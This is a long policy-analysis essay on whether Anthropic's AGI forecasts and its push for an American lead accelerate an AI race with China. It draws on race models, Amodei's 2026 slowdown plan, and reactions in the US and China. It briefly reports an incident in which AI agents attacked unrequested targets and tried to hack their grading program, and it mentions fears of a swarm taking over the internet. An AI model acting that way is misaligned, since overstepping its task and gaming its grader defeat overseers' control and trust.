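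They are less convincing on verification. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms control has worked best. But frontier AI companies in 2026 sell each generation of models to ordinary businesses, and the data centres that train those models could also train a more dangerous successor, so inspectors would have to look inside some of the world's most valuable companies.

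Tegmark's claim that each country would hold back alone needs much stronger assumptions. In the example, if the rival is going to race anyway, joining is better unless disaster is certain. Staying out can be better if a second racer makes the race much more dangerous. If one country racing alone carries a 10% risk of losing control, the other should stay out only if joining would push the risk above 70%. Tegmark may believe the added risk is about that large, but his essay gives no estimate.

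### Does a clear lead lower the risk?

p is fixed in the example, but Amodei and Anthropic expect a clear lead to lower it. If a lead cuts p from 0.3 to 0.1, racing alone is worth 0.90 instead of 0.70 and again beats mutual restraint. So if a lead does improve safety, an agreement with China becomes harder to keep.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a team's lead in an AI race affects the safety level it chooses. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success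 at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.25 gives a 25% chance of a good outcome and a lead of 0.5 gives 50%. This supports Amodei's case for a larger lead, but the result depends just as much on enmity. If a policy widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 50% to about 38%. The entente strategy could easily raise enmity, because it aims to isolate adversaries until they give in.

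In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing who is ahead also increases the danger. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Halving the teams' enmity lowers the 67% risk to 42%. But no team can choose to stop, so the model cannot show whether a lead is safer than an agreement.

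*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of a pause and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Countries are most likely to be stuck in a race when they are nearly level, which again favours a clear lead. With a wider gap, the leader may find it rational to pause, but the follower may then race to overtake it. If the follower does so, pausing makes the leader safer only while it stays ahead.

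### How a forecast could speed up a race

Before Anthropic existed, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished an actual race from talk of one. They worried that either could raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. More recent critics describe several ways in which talk of a race might lead to an actual one.

Forecasts can speed up the race most directly by attracting money. A deadline like the deck's gives investors a reason to hurry, and rivals must then raise more to keep up. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to how AI companies attract investment. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 in a widely read 2024 essay, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy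 companies, chips and data centres. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

Talk of a deadline can also affect how companies treat their staff and how governments weigh the risks. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win. In their model, two countries repeatedly choose between normal and accelerated development until AGI arrives. They conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns from steady progress then matter more.

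But their formula implies that this is true only if the gain from being first outweighs the danger of rushing. If the danger is greater, a nearer date makes cooperation easier, because the disaster is nearer too. So whether short timelines encourage racing depends on what people expect the outcome to be. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

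Governments have picked up much of this language. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how three ideas became popular in Washington under President Biden: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer calls Amodei a key player in promoting them. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to TechCentral.ie, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had based an AI forecast on the views of Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

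Once people accept that there is a race, regulation can seem like giving up the lead. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, bring it up in every policy proposal.

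Katzke and Futerman argue that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. This is the most specific criticism of Anthropic's own words. Chinese officials could be alarmed by what Amodei wants to do with AGI even if they disagree with him about the technology.

Whether Anthropic's forecasts and arguments speed up the race depends partly on whether China was already racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project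 would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Some Chinese companies do aim for superintelligence, though. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to it, with more than $53 billion in investment.

### What can Anthropic say in reply?

Talk of an AI race with China is older than Anthropic. American alarm rose sharply in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulation could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

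Talk of a race doesn't depend on belief in short timelines either. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is close, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction". The administration still says it is in a race, but it wants to win by getting the world to use American technology. Nvidia uses the race to argue against the chip controls that Anthropic supports. The administration and Nvidia would probably be making much the same arguments if Amodei had never published a forecast.

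The forecasts also seem sincere, and AI forecasts have often been too cautious. Tegmark recalls that in the mid-2010s most AI researchers thought something as capable as GPT-4 was decades away. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect this within a decade. A sincere and accurate forecast can still speed up a race, but withholding it would leave governments less time to prepare.

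Anthropic's best reply is that warnings about AI have also built support for limits on it. Roussel and colleagues point to the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to a statement two months later that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement. Polling found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and commissioned some of the polling. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly.

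The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone, because they make AI seem all-powerful and feed the idea that America must keep it from China. But if describing AI as extremely powerful were enough to cause racing, Tegmark would be as responsible as Amodei. Unlike Tegmark, Amodei adds a call to lead. An official who reads him learns both that powerful AI could be a catastrophe and that it would be a great prize, and can act on either.

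### What is known about cause and effect

None of this work measures how a particular message affected a particular decision. The game models show how people might respond if they held certain beliefs, but don't explain where those beliefs came from. Histories of the race narrative show who said what and when, but race talk spread while AI models were improving quickly, and that progress alone would have attracted money and political attention.

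Anthropic's published statements can't be blamed for the Biden administration's sweeping chip controls, which were introduced in October 2022, six months before the deck reached the press and two years before the entente essay. WIRED traced much of the work behind the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. This supports AI Now's view that such ideas influenced export controls, but they did so without Amodei's essays. The commission called for a Manhattan Project a month after the entente essay, but that left very little time for the essay to influence an annual report, and Aschenbrenner had already made a similar case that June.

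The China scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark about a government document, but Anthropic's critics would need more evidence of this kind.

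Anthropic's products have probably done more to speed up its competitors than the investor deck or Amodei's essays have. Competitors visibly responded to Claude Code with coding tools of their own, and no comparable record links either the deck or the essays to a rival's decision. The essays may well have had more influence on export controls after 2024 than on competitors, since Amodei was asking for a specific policy from officials who already cared about it.

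Better evidence would have to come partly from private records, such as board papers and investment memos, which could show whether rivals cited Anthropic's forecasts when they raised spending or shortened safety tests. Chinese policy documents could show whether officials cited the entente essay. Researchers could also compare spending plans just before and after each statement, leaving out periods when a major new model appeared. They would need to measure safety work too, since a company can spend more without becoming more reckless.

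An experiment could test the effect of each part of Amodei's message. Researchers would give congressional staff and investors versions of the same forecast, with an early or a late date, with or without a warning about losing control of AI, and with or without a call for democracies to lead. They would then ask each person whether to fund faster development, support binding safety rules or open talks with China. If the critics are right, the call to lead should increase support for faster development even among people who have read the warning.

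## Can Anthropic seek a lead and a slowdown at the same time?

In September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry, including Anthropic, to slow down, without withdrawing his case for leading. He wants American laboratories to take more time over each advance while China falls further behind. Whether he can have both depends on how much time a lead gives those laboratories.

### From limited rules to a slower pace

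Amodei has long held that the two aims are compatible. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, asked him how someone who worried about racing could support export controls. He answered that the two "aren't really opposed". He was still concerned about a race, particularly one between equally matched countries.

In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* for limited rules while governments learned whether the evidence justified stronger ones. He considered stopping AI untenable, but thought denying China chips could give democracies time to build it more carefully. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work, and that within one or two years a model might be able to build its successor without help. In February he was reportedly open to a mutual slowdown that the United States and China could both verify.

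By June Amodei thought there was enough evidence, largely because of Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He also renewed his call for a coalition of democracies, and wrote that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. His proposed rules would cover what companies release but would not limit how fast they build.

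On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, and he noted that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

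Some of the pressure came from inside Anthropic. Four days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

### The September plan

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators from outside groups such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. They could check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

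Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies would keep training models throughout, but they would take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

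He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

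The toughest dilemma, in Amodei's view, is what to do if China does not slow down. His answer, which Bauschard (2026) examines in *The Race to What?*, is that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. So he also wants to widen that lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

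Amodei's reason for preferring an American lead is hard to reconcile with his reasons for slowing down. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he warns that Chinese projects will run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet the incident that alarmed him began with an American company's agents. Bauschard adds that Amodei describes AI that might escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will obey whichever state owns it.

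### How much time does a lead buy?

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, meaning the follower needs six months to get where the leader is now. If the leader drops to half speed, it makes six months' progress in a year while the follower makes twelve, so the follower catches up after 12 months. A leader 18 months ahead can run at half speed for 36 months before losing its lead. The time a lead lasts is its length divided by the fraction of speed the leader gives up.

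| Lead | Months until level if the leader stops | At half speed | At three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 18 months | 18 | 36 | 72 |

A leader six months ahead can delay reaching a dangerous level of ability by at most six months without losing its lead, whether it stops completely or slows slightly for years. Under Amodei's rule, democracies should not delay by more than their lead.

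CAISI estimated in the spring that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, so American companies could use up their whole lead and still fall short of the extra year or two he wants. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic set as a goal in May would be just enough.

The United States can slow down and still extend its lead, but only if China slows down more. If American companies worked at three-quarter speed and chip controls held China to half speed, the eight-month lead would grow by three months a year. If the controls held China only to three-quarter speed, the lead would stay the same, and if they had no effect, it would be gone in 32 months. Half speed for China is conceivable, given the delays Moonshot expects if it loses its overseas computing. But the controls have been in place since 2022 and have not noticeably widened the lead.

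Timing is a weak point in the plan. If an eight-month lead grew by three months a year, it would take 16 months to become a one-year lead and more than five years to become a two-year lead. The internet-wide swarm Amodei describes could arrive within 6 to 12 months of his essay, so most of the extra time would come after the danger he wants it for.

Washington may not provide the controls either. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls robustly, but treats a middle path as more likely than either.

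### What would shorten the time

The calculation treats the United States as a single leader, but American companies are also competing with each other. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google is far shorter than eight months, if it has one at all. If a rival were one month behind, a company that slowed to half speed on its own would lose first place in two months. The plan therefore depends heavily on agreement among American companies.

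Commercial pressure could affect Anthropic even sooner. Customers who pay by usage could leave as soon as a competitor's model looked better, and the company would still owe the money it has promised for computing.

Distillation could also use up the lead faster. If it let a Chinese company work at one and a half times its normal speed while American companies worked at half speed, an eight-month lead would last eight months instead of 16. A leader could partly offset this by holding back its newest models, which would slow a follower that relies on copying them. But that helps only if the company can keep those models secure, and it does nothing for safety if staff keep using them to build stronger ones.

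A lead also allows less delay when all developers speed up. If everyone's pace doubles, a developer that was eight months ahead can delay for only four months before losing its lead. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is therefore also a reason why the lead will allow less delay.

Nobody knows very precisely how large the lead is, and public tests leave out models that companies haven't released. Epoch AI's range runs from 4 to 14 months. If a government planned around a 14-month lead but had only 4 months, it would discover the mistake after China had caught up.

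### The American reaction

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, did too. Their support matters because each of them runs, or helps to run, a company that would have to slow down, but it does not commit them to a particular speed. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, saw the idea of a global slowdown gaining traction. An open letter on being able to pace frontier AI development drew 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading laboratories, and Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

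Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the proposal. He has a commercial interest in a faster race because Nvidia sells the chips it would use, though Anthropic's motives are open to similar suspicion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had posted that week about the importance of winning. The objection would be sound if American companies slowed by more than their lead, but Amodei's rule forbids that. Leavy also assumes China would overtake them as soon as it could. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a different strategy, "fast follow", in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production while trying to keep its models no more than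 one or two years behind. With that strategy, China would gain less from a short American slowdown, although it might change its plan if the lead came within reach.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied that companies are already free to slow down. Legally they are, but the first company to do so loses customers to a close rival and barely delays the technology. Sacks's reply is a better answer to the charge that government is forcing companies to hurry than to Amodei's request for coordination.

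The legal risk of coordinating became obvious within a week. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal limit on the pace of AI development would avoid much of this risk, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

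In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, asked who should be in charge. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. He also rejected the comparison between METR and the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

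This is a fair criticism of what Anthropic can do alone. METR can report a problem, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run, and Anthropic has already withheld from publication much of the evidence METR found most useful. The criticism is less fair to Amodei's whole position, because he had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, and in November he proposed writing embedded evaluators into law.

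### The reaction in China

Stan reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", but the ministry may not have been talking about Amodei. According to Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper that carried the remarks, the ministry made them days before the essay came out, in response to American accusations of distillation. The quotation shows how Beijing views American restrictions, which Amodei supports, but it is weak evidence that Beijing officially replied to his plan.

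The experts Global Times interviewed did address Amodei directly. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found a contradiction. Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide will need China's cooperation, yet he wants to hold back China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought he was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation.

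A state newspaper chose which critics to quote, and commercial motives do not make an argument wrong. Xiang's point is harder to dismiss. A country can put pressure on a rival and negotiate with it at the same time, as the superpowers did over nuclear weapons, so the two aims don't logically contradict each other. But the rival has to be able to get the pressure lifted by making concessions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes his aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". On those terms, China would be agreeing to slow down while the chip controls stayed in place.

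Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on without him. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates his view that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap, and that he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. One blog post cannot show what Chinese laboratories think, but it shows that at least one engineer sees the prospect of a lasting Anthropic lead as a reason to keep working.

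### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic has kept the promise it made alone, and by the end of November had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. It has also reportedly put its next model on hold until January. If the report is right, even a short hold could let an American rival overtake Anthropic, though it would reduce the lead over China only slightly.

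Anthropic's filings also describe acceleration. In an amended prospectus dated 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It was thus telling investors to expect the acceleration that its chief executive had told the public to restrain. The two statements are compatible, since a company that expects to speed up has more reason to want a limit, but any slowdown would have to start from a much faster pace.

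Amodei now concedes part of the critics' argument about leading. He writes that the race to the top works better for the company in front, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can still pull others upwards from behind, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for always staying first, because Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

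Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Outsiders can't easily rely on a promise to stop that depends on the company's own optimism.

### A pause that includes China

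On 6 December Amodei said he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, Betz reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

This is stricter than his September rule. Under that rule, democracies may slow down by as much as their lead, so with an eight-month lead the United States could pause for two or three months, whatever China does. In the table, stopping for two months uses up exactly as much of the lead as four months at half speed. There may be practical reasons to treat a pause differently from a slowdown, since a pause could be hard to end, but its effect on the lead isn't one of them.

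In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume their research, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and his colleagues disagree with Amodei about China largely because they think AI is harder to make safe. They think that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead, while Amodei hopes that a year or two would go a long way.

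If Lifland is right, the chip controls cannot gain enough time and would be more useful as something to trade. China might accept verified limits on its largest training runs in return for chips it could use under inspection. The two governments have at least started talking. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a hotline is useful even to countries that intend to keep competing.
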